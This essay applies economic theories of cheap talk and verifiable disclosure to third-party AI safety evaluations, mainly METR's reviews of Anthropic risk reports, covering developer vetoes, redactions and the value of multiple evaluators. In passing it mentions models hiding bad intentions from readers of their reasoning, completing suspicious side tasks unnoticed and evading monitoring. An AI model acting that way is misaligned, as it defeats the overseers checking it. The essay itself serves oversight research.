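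METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", a phrase that could fit a wide range of probabilities. The vague wording doesn't show that METR was biased, because honest evaluators also use vague words when they are unsure, and METR gave pages of reasons that readers could examine.

Bias hurts the evaluator too. Its expected loss in the example is about 0.041, but would be 0.01 if it could commit in advance to reporting *s* exactly. Even an evaluator that sympathises with the developer therefore has a reason to want its data published, since readers would then believe its good news.

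### Sending the report through the developer

The developer often reads the report before the public does. In *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (2013), Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada studied messages that pass along a chain of people, each of whom can change them.

We keep the same evaluator and assume for now that the developer knows only what the evaluator tells it. On hearing "below 0.3", the developer expects safety of about 0.15. If the developer's own bias is 0.2, it would like the reader to believe 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the developer passes the warning on. If its bias is 0.3, it would like the reader to believe 0.45, so it replaces the warning with a reassurance. The reader expects this and learns nothing from either message. The developer therefore passes the information on if its bias is below 0.25, and the information is lost if the bias is greater.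 Ambrus and his co-authors proved more generally that intermediaries cannot improve communication if nobody in the chain randomises.

Developers usually know a lot about their own systems, which makes matters worse. If the developer knows *s* exactly and can rewrite the report, the evaluator tells the developer nothing new, so the reader learns only what the developer could have credibly said alone. With a bias of 0.2, the developer can credibly say only whether *s* is below or above 0.1, and the reader's error roughly doubles, from 0.031 to 0.061.

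Randomising the reports can make them more informative. Suppose the evaluator's bias is 0.25, so that it could convey nothing directly. A mediator passes on every warning but replaces one in six reassurances, chosen at random, with a warning. The evaluator can then credibly warn about systems with a safety level below 0.2. The reader estimates 0.3 after a warning, because some warnings concern safer systems, and 0.6 after a reassurance. If the safety level is exactly 0.2, the evaluator wants the reader to believe 0.45, halfway between the two estimates, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. The reader's squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.063. The false alarms help because they make a warning lower the reader's estimate by less, which makes the evaluator more willing to give a true one.

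A mediator with interests of its own might not follow such a rule. But Maxim Ivanov's *Communication via a Strategic Mediator* (2010) shows that a self-interested mediator with the right bias can serve the reader as well as the best impartial one. In the example, the right bias is 0.15 towards alarm. After hearing a reassurance, such a mediator would like the reader to believe 0.45, which is equally far from 0.3 and 0.6, so it is willing to randomise between them. A developer that leans towards reassurance would never replace good news with bad. A cautious regulator would make a better mediator, though I doubt any regulator would want to admit to issuing random false alarms.

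### When silence is bad news

Developers cannot usually rewrite METR's reports, but they can often remove things from them. Verifiable disclosure is the better model for that.

Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who can show a buyer evidence about a product or withhold it, but can't lie about it. Suppose an evaluator grades a system from 1 (worst) to 5, all grades are equally likely, and the developer decides whether to publish the grade. If readers treated silence as an average grade of 3, developers with a 4 or 5 would publish. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a developer with a 3 would publish too. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a developer with a 2 would also publish. Only a 1 would stay unpublished, and readers would infer it from the silence. The result is full revelation, in which readers learn everything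 the evaluator knows even though nobody forced the developer to publish.

The argument depends on readers knowing that a grade exists. Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined companies whose investors can't tell whether managers have anything to disclose. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and look the same to investors as a manager with no news.

Suppose that 30 of 100 systems have a hazard (the figures are invented). A successful evaluation establishes whether a system has the hazard. The developer publishes clean results and suppresses bad ones, and readers don't hear about failed evaluations either. Readers therefore see no report on any of the 30 hazardous systems or on any harmless system whose evaluation failed.

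| Share of evaluations that succeed | Hazardous systems followed by silence | Harmless systems followed by silence | Chance of a hazard, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| 20% | 30 | 56 | 35% |
| 0% | 30 | 70 | 30% |

At an 80% success rate, silence raises the reader's estimate from 30% to 68%, so suppressing bad news makes the reader much more suspicious. At 20%, the estimate rises only to 35%, so the developer can hide the six hazards the evaluator did find without raising much suspicion. A developer that expects bad results therefore benefits if the public thinks evaluations are unreliable, or doesn't know that one took place.

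An evaluator can remove much of this cover by announcing its work. If it says that an evaluation has begun, readers know that somebody looked, and if it says that the evaluation has succeeded, they know that the top row of the table applies. METR was free to announce the Opus 4.6 review while it was under way, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, readers would still have had to guess whether METR had found something alarming or was only in a dispute over trade secrets.

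### METR's terms with Anthropic

These terms have varied across METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The Opus 4.6 review followed in March 2026. In the autumn, METR published separate reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

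| METR's review | Could Anthropic block it? | What could Anthropic remove? | What did METR tell readers about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | METR mentions no veto, only a publication review under a nondisclosure agreement | Confidential information, by informal understanding | Anthropic made no changes |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Yes | Sensitive information | METR reworded one minor point, which no major conclusion depended on |
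| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Yes | Any part | Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions during the publication review |
| Automated R&D section, November 2026 | METR lists only a redaction right | Any non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

In March METR said it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions. Anthropic still held a veto over the October review, which came out five days after the company announced that it couldn't veto the findings of METR's embedded team. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun that review under the older terms. They also had much less information than the embedded team, since they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report.

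Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews, but an unused veto can still affect a report, because an evaluator that wants to publish may leave out whatever it expects the developer to reject. METR's assurance that its conclusions didn't change during publication review can't rule this out, because it covers only what happened after METR had written a draft.

The March review gives some evidence against such timidity. METR graded a central claim "Uncertain" and published unflattering details that Anthropic had told it privately. An automated scan for dangerous incentives had failed on 4% of Anthropic's training environments, although a basic human check found nothing to suggest that these were worse than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic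 had reported. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the test but made it slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments, which an evaluator writing only to please Anthropic would not have mentioned.

### What METR's redaction statements tell the reader

METR's statements cover cuts both to its own reviews and to the Anthropic reports it reviewed. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts to Anthropic's report. METR looked at how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether it had fairly balanced commercial interests against the public's interest, and whether any of the cuts affected METR's disagreements with the report.

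METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred. Readers can therefore ask what was in each marked gap, and if they trust METR's confirmation, they don't have to suspect hidden gaps elsewhere. Milgrom's argument can then apply to individual passages, because readers know that the developer held something back.

Only two of the pilot report's redactions mattered to METR's assessment. They concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information, and the final report gave readers at least an outline of what METR had received. METR thought all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report protected Anthropic and barely reduced public understanding, but that Anthropic could safely have published some of the information in one of them.

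Such statements can miss facts that the developer never put in its report, since it doesn't need to redact them. METR said that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out each piece of information that Anthropic had shared only in private correspondence. For the 2025 pilot, METR published the list of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

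One of those answers also tests the assumption that evidence can't be faked. Anthropic at first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR, but METR would have relied on a doubtful statement if it hadn't asked. METR also wanted to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers. It had spoken to only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

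The November 2026 review shows that a developer with the right to redact a report may still let the evaluator publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. On the same day, METR published a longer study, which estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had cut much of the evidence, including, as METR acknowledged, some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found no bottleneck that would stop development from accelerating further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

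Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

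His argument is serious, but heavy redaction also makes each cut less informative. Suppose one passage in ten is damaging to a developer, and the developer removes 90% of those. If it also removes 10% of the harmless passages to protect trade secrets, a marked cut has a 50% chance of hiding something damaging. If it removes half of the harmless ones, the chance falls to 17%. Legitimate secrets help conceal embarrassing facts, as failed evaluations do in Dye's model. The reader then needs the evaluator to say how much its conclusions depend on the missing passages, and has to trust what it says.

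Readers of the acceleration study can't easily correct for bias either, because it isn't clear which result Anthropic would prefer. Its chief executive was calling for a slower industry, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports his case. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and such evidence might attract investors or make them worry about regulation. If METR had reported that nothing unusual was happening, readers could more easily have applied their usual suspicion of good news.

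### Removals the evaluator could not report

METR used a looser rule in its Frontier Risk Report on four developers. Each developer could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR noted a cut only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. This kept the report readable, but a reader who found no note could infer only that METR didn't consider any cut highly relevant. Developers could also withdraw partway through for any reason. Unless METR had named the participants in advance, readers would have had no reason to suspect that one had left.

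Once the study was finished, the developers had less power over it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, without asking for their approval, though it made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The summer pilot at OpenAI gave readers less information. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. The terms Reuters reported do not include a veto over the whole summary.

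Readers can infer almost nothing about the evaluators' findings from the agreement to publish only a summary, because it would have applied to good and bad findings alike. They could have learned more from any redactions, since OpenAI would have chosen those after seeing the text. But readers couldn't learn from the evaluators whether OpenAI had redacted anything, so they were in the position of Dye's investors. They could reasonably believe the weaknesses in the summary, which OpenAI had little reason to invent, but they couldn't conclude that a problem missing from the summary was also missing from the full report.

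OpenAI told Reuters in October that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot's terms did not meet that standard. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and the autumn agreements went further. METR may publicly question Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo may explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions.

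## When does a second evaluator make reports more truthful?

When a developer cuts the evidence from one evaluator's report, a second evaluator who has seen that evidence could contradict a misleading conclusion or repeat it. The outcome depends on what the two evaluators want, how much they know and whether they talk to each other first.

### Two evaluators who both want to reassure

Safety again runs from 0 to 1, and the figures in these examples are illustrative. Two evaluators know that a system's safety is 0.4, and both want the reader to believe it is 0.5. Either evaluator alone could credibly say only whether safety was below or above 0.3. Suppose instead that both report a number at the same time, without consulting each other, and the reader acts on the lower number.

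The reader acts on the lower of the two reports, so if one evaluator honestly reports 0.4, the other cannot raise the reader's estimate. Reporting 0.5 leaves the estimate at 0.4, and reporting 0.3 lowers it to 0.3, further from what the evaluator wants. Neither evaluator gains by misreporting when the other is honest, and the same holds at every other level of safety. The reader therefore learns the exact level, and the average error falls from 0.145 to zero. This result holds for any size of bias, as long as both evaluators are biased towards reassurance. If both were biased towards alarm, the reader would act on the higher report.

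The rule gives only a weak reason for honesty, because an evaluator who exaggerates loses nothing either. That makes it easy to break.

Two evaluators can still inflate their reports if the second reads the first one's report before writing its own. When the first reports 0.5, the second reports 0.5 too, because it also wants the reader to believe 0.5. The lower of the two reports is then 0.1 too high. If the reader subtracts 0.1 to correct for this, the evaluators will inflate their reports just as a single evaluator would.

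Collusion has the same effect. In a 1999 draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, the economist Marco Battaglini discussed a mirror image of this rule, in which both experts want a lower estimate and the reader acts on the higher report. He pointed out that experts who meet beforehand can agree to shade their reports together, and that neither has anything to lose by it. Nobody would need to enforce such an agreement. In the example, both evaluators get exactly the estimate they want by reporting 0.5, so neither has a reason to go back to 0.4.

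Measurement errors undermine the rule even when the evaluators never speak to each other. Suppose that each evaluator's measurement is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, and that the two errors are independent. An evaluator who measures 0.35 knows that the other may have measured 0.45. In that case, reporting 0.45 instead of 0.35 raises the reader's estimate by 0.1. If the other measured 0.35 or less, the exaggeration changes nothing. Both evaluators will therefore exaggerate, since doing so can help them and can't hurt them.

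Battaglini proved more generally that when two biased experts report on a single scale, truthful reporting breaks down if there is even a tiny chance that one of them has observed the wrong value. If the experts never make mistakes, the reader can treat any disagreement as proof that someone lied, and respond in whatever way best deters lying. Once honest experts can disagree, the reader has to estimate the true value from both reports, and at least one expert can then shift that estimate in its favour.

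The lower-report rule therefore works only if evaluators know the answer exactly, are biased in the same direction and have no contact before they report. AI evaluators don't know the answer exactly, as METR's "Uncertain" grade for Opus 4.6 shows. Contact is also common. For example, METR and Redwood Research wrote their report on the Hugging Face attack together. And because evaluators publish at different times, a later one can usually read what an earlier one concluded. This last problem is the easiest to fix, because a regulator or a developer's board could collect sealed reports and release them on the same day, although that wouldn't stop evaluators from agreeing beforehand on what to say.

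### Evaluators who lean in opposite directions

*A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two experts one after the other. In the model, consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

In a small example, an optimistic evaluator wants the reader's estimate of safety to be 0.1 above the truth, and a pessimistic one wants it 0.1 below. The optimist says only whether it sees serious danger, which it reports when safety is below 0.2. The pessimist says only whether it sees strong evidence of safety, which it reports when safety is above 0.8. The reader estimates 0.1 if the optimist reports danger, 0.9 if the pessimist reports safety, and 0.5 otherwise.

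Each evaluator influences the reader when it reports against its own leaning, and neither wants to move its boundary. When safety is exactly 0.2, the optimist would like the reader to believe 0.3, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, so it is equally happy with either belief. The same reasoning applies to the pessimist at 0.8, in the opposite direction. The reader's average error is 0.11, compared with 0.145 for the best report from one evaluator alone, and the result is the same if the pessimist hears the optimist first.

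The reader still doesn't learn everything. Krishna and Morgan proved that two experts who each speak once, in turn, can never reveal the whole truth. Suppose the reader accepts the optimist's number unless the pessimist objects, in which case the reader subtracts 0.2. This rule works against small exaggerations. If safety is 0.4 and the optimist says 0.45, the pessimist objects and the estimate drops to 0.25. But if the optimist says 0.7, the pessimist objects and the estimate drops to 0.5, which is what the optimist wanted. According to Krishna and Morgan, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

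Two experts who report simultaneously can in principle reveal everything without a debate. Battaglini's draft shows that this is possible when their biases are opposed and add up to no more than half the length of the scale, and here they add up to 0.2. But if the optimist says 0.5 and the pessimist says 0.4, the reader has to conclude that safety is at most 0.3 or at least 0.6, because anything in between would reward one of them for lying. The reader seems to have little reason to believe a number so far from both reports. Battaglini did not think such outcomes plausible, and they also break down once experts can make mistakes.

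Some AI evaluators probably have opposite biases. An evaluator that relies on developers for access or contracts has a reason to give reassuring reports, while an organisation that exists to prevent catastrophe may be quicker to predict one. But the same organisation can face both pressures, and these models assume that the reader knows the direction and size of each evaluator's bias.

The developer is also an informed party with a strong interest in reassuring others, and it usually reports first. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, an outside evaluator may therefore already be the second expert. It would add nothing if it leaned the same way as the developer, but would always help if it leaned towards alarm. This is a reason to include at least one sceptic, even if its general outlook seems extreme, and to avoid choosing evaluators because they are easy to work with.

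Anthropic's replies to METR's objections about the Opus 4.6 report were something like a rebuttal. But much of the exchange was private, so readers did not see the debate that, according to the theory, makes the experts more truthful.

### Evaluators who report on several subjects

An evaluator may have reason to distort the truth about one subject but not another. Battaglini (2002), in the published version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that two experts can then usually reveal everything, however biased they are.

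In the easiest case, one evaluator wants to understate biological risk but is neutral about cyber risk, and the other wants to understate cyber risk but is neutral about biological risk. The reader believes each evaluator only on the subject where it is neutral, so neither can affect the reader's view of the subject it would like to distort.

Surprisingly, this can also work if both evaluators want to understate both risks. Let a system's true safety be 0.5 for biology and 0.4 for cyber. Evaluator A wants the reader to think that the system is 0.1 safer on both. Evaluator B wants it to look 0.2 safer on biology and 0.1 safer on cyber. The reader asks them for different combinations of the two numbers:

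- B reports the sum, biology + cyber, which is truthfully 0.9.
- A reports a weighted sum, 2 × biology + cyber, which is truthfully 1.4.

Subtracting B's number from A's gives the reader 0.5 for biology, which leaves 0.4 for cyber. Both evaluators do best by telling the truth. If A tries to reassure the reader by raising its number to 1.5, the reader calculates 0.6 for biology but only 0.3 for cyber. Because B's number fixes the sum, A can make one subject look safer only by making the other look more dangerous. A's loss, the squared distance between the reader's estimates and the ones A wants, doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. If B raises its number from 0.9 to 1.0, the reader calculates 0.4 for biology and 0.6 for cyber, and B's loss doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

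The reader has chosen the questions so that each evaluator can move the estimates only in a direction where lying does it no good. This is possible whatever the size of the two biases, unless they fall along the same line. If B wanted the system to look 0.2 safer on both subjects, its bias would be exactly twice A's, the two questions would be the same, and the method would fail.

The arrangement is more robust than the lower-report rule. If safety has no upper or lower limit, every pair of numbers corresponds to some possible pair of safety levels, so the reader never has to decide what a contradiction means. Secret agreements between the evaluators also tend to fail. Suppose that A and B agree to lead the reader to 0.6 for biology and 0.5 for cyber, an outcome both prefer to the truth. B must then report a sum of 1.1, and A a weighted sum of 1.7. But if A does so, B does better by reporting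 1.08. Battaglini's draft shows that when losses grow with the square of the distance, as they do here, at least one evaluator gains by breaking any agreement to lie.

Political scientists had wondered why the United States Congress takes advice from committees with more extreme views than its own. Battaglini offered this result as a partial answer, because advisers with extreme views can be informative if they are extreme in different directions.

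#### What weakens the result

Safety levels on a scale from 0 to 1 do have limits, and Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender Cheap Talk with Restricted State Spaces*, found that such limits matter a great deal. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favours education and the other favours the military. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker would take the education figure from the adviser who favours the military, and the military figure from the adviser who favours education. But the two figures may add up to more than the whole budget, and the policymaker's response when they do determines whether the advisers have a reason to be honest.

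In the safety example, A could report 2.5 while B reports 0.9, which would imply an impossible biological safety score of 1.6. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when both evaluators are biased in the same direction on every subject, the reader can get the truth from them, however biased they are, by threatening to assume the worst on every subject whenever their reports conflict. Both evaluators would hate that outcome, so neither lies. If their biases point in different directions on some subject, this threat no longer deters both of them. With two subjects scored from 0 to 1, full revelation is impossible if one evaluator's bias exceeds 0.5 on both and the other is biased in the opposite direction on at least one. It remains possible if both evaluators' biases are small enough.

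Two careful laboratories can get slightly different scores from the same model, so readers should not assume the worst whenever reports conflict. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also looked for outcomes in which a small disagreement changes the reader's view only slightly. Under this condition, full revelation fails on the same scales whenever one evaluator leans towards reassurance on every subject and the other leans towards alarm on any of them, even if both biases are tiny. They also found that two evaluators can always convey something, however large their biases, as long as those biases are not exactly opposite, whereas a single evaluator on a single scale can convey nothing once its bias is large enough.

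One dedicated evaluator could get some of the same benefit by covering many subjects. Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showed in *Comparative Cheap Talk* (2007) that a single expert can often credibly rank several issues. An evaluator who says biology is a bigger worry than cyber reassures readers about cyber only by alarming them about biology, so the evaluator has less to gain from a false ranking.

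But readers can often infer something about one subject from what an evaluator says about another. If systems that are dangerous in one way tend to be dangerous in other ways, a frank statement about biological risks also affects what readers believe about cyber risks, and an evaluator who cares about both will take that into account. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) showed that such spillovers limit what one expert can convey. An earlier version, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that when the expert's interests differ greatly from the reader's, informative reports depend on assumptions that almost any small change would upset. Adding subjects is therefore a poor substitute for adding an evaluator when the evaluator's bias is large.

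Measurement error weakens Battaglini's result but does not overturn it. In *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (Battaglini, 2004), experts receive noisy information and full revelation is never possible, but the resulting loss can shrink towards zero as their information becomes more precise. The loss can also shrink towards zero as the number of experts grows, even if each one's information stays poor and all of them have large, similar biases. Of all these results, this last one most directly supports using many evaluators. The gain depends on the evaluators' errors having different causes, which may not be true when they all work from the developer's records.

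#### Neutral evaluators and expert evaluators

Battaglini's method would be awkward to apply to AI. The reader relies on each evaluator for the subjects in which it has no stake, but organisations tend to have a stake in the subjects they know best. A biosecurity nonprofit such as SecureBio was presumably founded by people who worry about biological weapons. If this makes it lean towards alarm about biology, a reader using the method would ask SecureBio about sabotage and METR about biology, where METR lacks expertise. The theory avoids this problem only by assuming that both evaluators know everything.

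Readers would also need to know the direction of each evaluator's bias quite precisely, since the right questions depend on it. In the example, the reader could not have chosen the weights without knowing that B cared twice as much about biology as about cyber. Nobody has measured this for METR, Apollo or Transluce. A reader can still use a rougher version of the advice by giving extra weight to what an evaluator says about subjects that it has the skill to judge and that affect neither its income nor its reputation.

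### When evaluators can show their evidence

So far the evaluators have only made claims. If they can publish transcripts, test scores or code, opposed interests become much more useful.

Battaglini's draft cites the political scientist David Austen-Smith's account of the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter rules gave the House a great deal of information about health and the environment but almost none about the economy. Opponents, including the car industry, argued almost entirely about jobs. Neither side gave a balanced account, but the House heard about the effects on health, the environment and jobs.

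Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this kind of contest brings out all the evidence. As in Milgrom's earlier model of sellers, a sophisticated reader who knows what evidence should exist assumes that anything withheld is unfavorable, and so may not need competition. Competition helps most when the reader accepts the evidence presented without asking what is missing.

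Suppose that all the evidence supports a safety estimate of 0.4 for a system, but a credulous reader has seen only part of it and believes 0.5. If two evaluators both want the reader to believe 0.5, neither will publish the rest. They would correct the reader only if the estimate fell below 0.4 or rose above 0.6. If one of them instead wants the reader to believe 0.3, it will publish the missing evidence, and the estimate will fall to 0.4. The other, which still wants 0.5, will correct the reader if the estimate is below 0.4. For any mistaken estimate, at least one of the two prefers the truth, so the reader doesn't need to be suspicious or expert.

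The argument requires that both evaluators have the missing evidence and are free to publish it. In AI, the developer often controls both access to the evidence and its publication. Suppose that OpenAI invited its harshest critic to join Apollo's assessment under Apollo's terms. The critic would have a strong motive to publish a damaging transcript, but OpenAI could redact it from the critic's report as easily as from Apollo's. A developer with the right to redact every evaluator's report can keep the same evidence out of all of them, whatever the evaluators' motives. The second evaluator can still contradict a misleading summary, but readers must then weigh one unsupported claim against another.

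Competition between evaluators works better when they can produce evidence without the developer's permission. Once a model is on public sale, anyone can test it and publish the result. An outsider who has no access agreement and dislikes the developer might then usefully complement an embedded evaluator, despite seeing far less. This doesn't help with models that only the developer uses, since outsiders can't test them.

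### When another evaluator reduces what readers learn

Evaluators also choose which tests to run, often before anyone knows the results. An evaluator that wants a system to pass can choose a lenient test instead of suppressing unfavorable results.

Suppose that 30 of 100 systems are hazardous and that a regulator allows a system's release if the chance that it is hazardous is at most 12.5%. An evaluator that wants as many releases as possible would choose a test that passes all 70 harmless systems and catches only 20 of the 30 hazardous ones. Ten of the 80 systems that pass are hazardous, which is exactly 12.5%, so the regulator allows all 80 to be released. This happens even though the evaluator publishes every result and the regulator understands the test perfectly. A more cautious second evaluator with full access could add a test that catches the remaining ten hazardous systems.

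In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica give a condition under which adding such evaluators never makes the results strictly less informative, whatever the evaluators want. Each evaluator must be able, whatever tests the others are running, to add enough on its own to reach any more informative combination of results that the whole group could produce. Even then, the results with more evaluators could be better for some decisions and worse for others.

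An extra evaluator can do harm if evaluators can run only limited tests. In this example, an optimistic evaluator and a cautious one can each run one test, and the four combinations of results are equally common. The table gives the chance of a hazard for each combination.

| | Cautious evaluator's test: result X | Cautious evaluator's test: result Y |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist's test: good result | 0% | 20% |
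| Optimist's test: poor result | 60% | 40% |

The optimist's test alone is informative because it separates systems with a 10% chance of a hazard from those with a 50% chance. The cautious evaluator's test alone is useless because the chance is 30% after either result. The regulator allows unrestricted release if the chance is at most 20%, allows restricted release up to 50%, and blocks anything riskier. The optimist gains 1 from an unrestricted release, gains nothing from a restricted one, and loses 3 if the regulator blocks the system.

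When the optimist is the only evaluator, it runs its test. Half the systems get an unrestricted release and half a restricted one, and the optimist gains 0.5 on average. A second, cautious evaluator wants the regulator to block the riskiest systems and always runs its test. If the optimist runs its test too, the regulator blocks a quarter of the systems and the optimist loses 0.25 on average. The optimist does better to cancel its test and accept restricted release for every system. The regulator then has only the cautious evaluator's test, which is useless by itself, and a 30% estimate for every system, so it knows less than it did with the optimist alone.

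Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition fails here because the cautious evaluator cannot run the optimist's test. Their result also needs other conditions. Fei Li and Peter Norman's *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders* (2018) shows by counterexample that an extra sender can reduce information if the senders move in sequence, cannot coordinate their tests closely enough for one test to build on another, or choose between tests at random.

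The autumn 2026 arrangements look more like the table than the theorem. OpenAI gives each assessor access to particular models, records and claims, so none of them could reproduce the others' work. Some of their results also matter mainly in combination, such as Apollo's on detectable reasoning and METR's on monitoring. There is no sign that either would drop a test because of what the other might find, and dropping one quietly would be harder because both agreed their subjects with OpenAI in advance. However, a developer could use the same reasoning to refuse one assessor's request for data, because the answer would look bad beside another assessor's report.

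A developer would come closest to meeting the condition by giving a second evaluator the same deep access as the first, because an evaluator with broad access can usually run any test the other left out. Anthropic's top tier would work for this if it had more than one member.

### Readers who don't know whom to trust

Most of these models assume that the reader knows a lot about the evaluators' motives. But a member of the public who sees two conflicting reports on an AI system may not know which evaluator is competent. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Johannes Hörner and Paula Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who hears from an expert and from a quack who imitates the way the expert speaks. The quack sometimes tells the judge what the judge already believes. Judges who start with more precise information are more likely to identify the expert and learn the truth, so competing sources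 can widen the gap between well-informed and poorly informed audiences.

A regulator with its own technical staff could therefore learn a lot from a public disagreement between two evaluators, while other readers might just side with whichever report matched their opinion of the developer. It might help those readers if the evaluators also wrote a joint statement explaining exactly where they disagreed and which evidence would settle it. They would write it after both had filed their reports, because negotiating their wording before filing would give them an opportunity to agree on the same exaggeration.

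## How much do several evaluators add if they make the same errors?

Honest evaluators can all give the same wrong answer if the same fault misleads them. To isolate that problem, we assume from here on that every evaluator is honest and that none works less hard because others are checking the same claim. How much a second report adds then depends on how much its errors differ from those in the first.

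### Counting reports that share errors

Suppose *n* evaluators estimate the same number, such as the chance that a model could evade its developer's monitoring. Their estimates are right on average, but each has an error with variance *σ*² (the average of the squared error). Part of the error is common to all the evaluators, perhaps because they used the same faulty test, and the rest is each evaluator's own. Let *r* now be the share of the variance that comes from the common part, which is also the correlation between any two evaluators' errors.

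If a reader averages the reports, the evaluators' own errors partly cancel, and their contribution to the variance falls from (1 − *r*)*σ*² to (1 − *r*)*σ*²/*n*. The common error doesn't cancel at all. The variance of the average is therefore

*rσ*² + (1 − *r*)*σ*²/*n* = *σ*² [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

The average of *m* reports with unrelated errors would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reports:

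*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Four reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent ones. As the number of reports *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 any number of reports is worth at most two independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 2 reports are worth | 4 reports are worth | 10 reports are worth | Upper limit |
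|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which calls such upper limits "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) also calls it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

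Nobody has measured *r* for AI evaluators, but experts in other fields often agree closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five facts, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. These figures measure agreement between all the experts' judgments, including correct ones, so the correlation between their errors may be lower.

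Under the formula, four evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduce the typical error by only 21%. A single dedicated evaluator would match the four together if its typical error were 21% smaller than each of theirs. If the four evaluators' errors were uncorrelated, the dedicated evaluator's typical error would have to be half as large as each of theirs.

A reader who can add only one evaluator should consider how similar its errors are to the first one's, as well as its skill. Adding an equally accurate evaluator whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first one's raises the effective number of evaluators to 1.33. Adding one whose errors have twice the variance but are uncorrelated with the first one's raises it to 1.5, if the reader gives the weaker report half as much weight. Broomell and Budescu cite Hogarth (1978), who similarly found that a group gains more from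 members who lower its average correlation than from adding the best individuals. Skill still matters a lot. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study of how well people estimate correlations, averaging only the experts who did well individually gave the largest improvement.

### Hazards that no evaluator can reach

Averages matter less if the reader mainly wants at least one evaluator to find a serious hazard. Suppose each of four evaluators has a 50% chance of finding a given hazard. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

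Now suppose that 20% of hazards lie where the developer grants no access, for example in a version of the model used only inside the company. Each evaluator still finds half of all hazards, so it must find 62.5% of those it can reach (0.5/0.8) and miss 37.5%. All four then miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴ ≈ 0.216,

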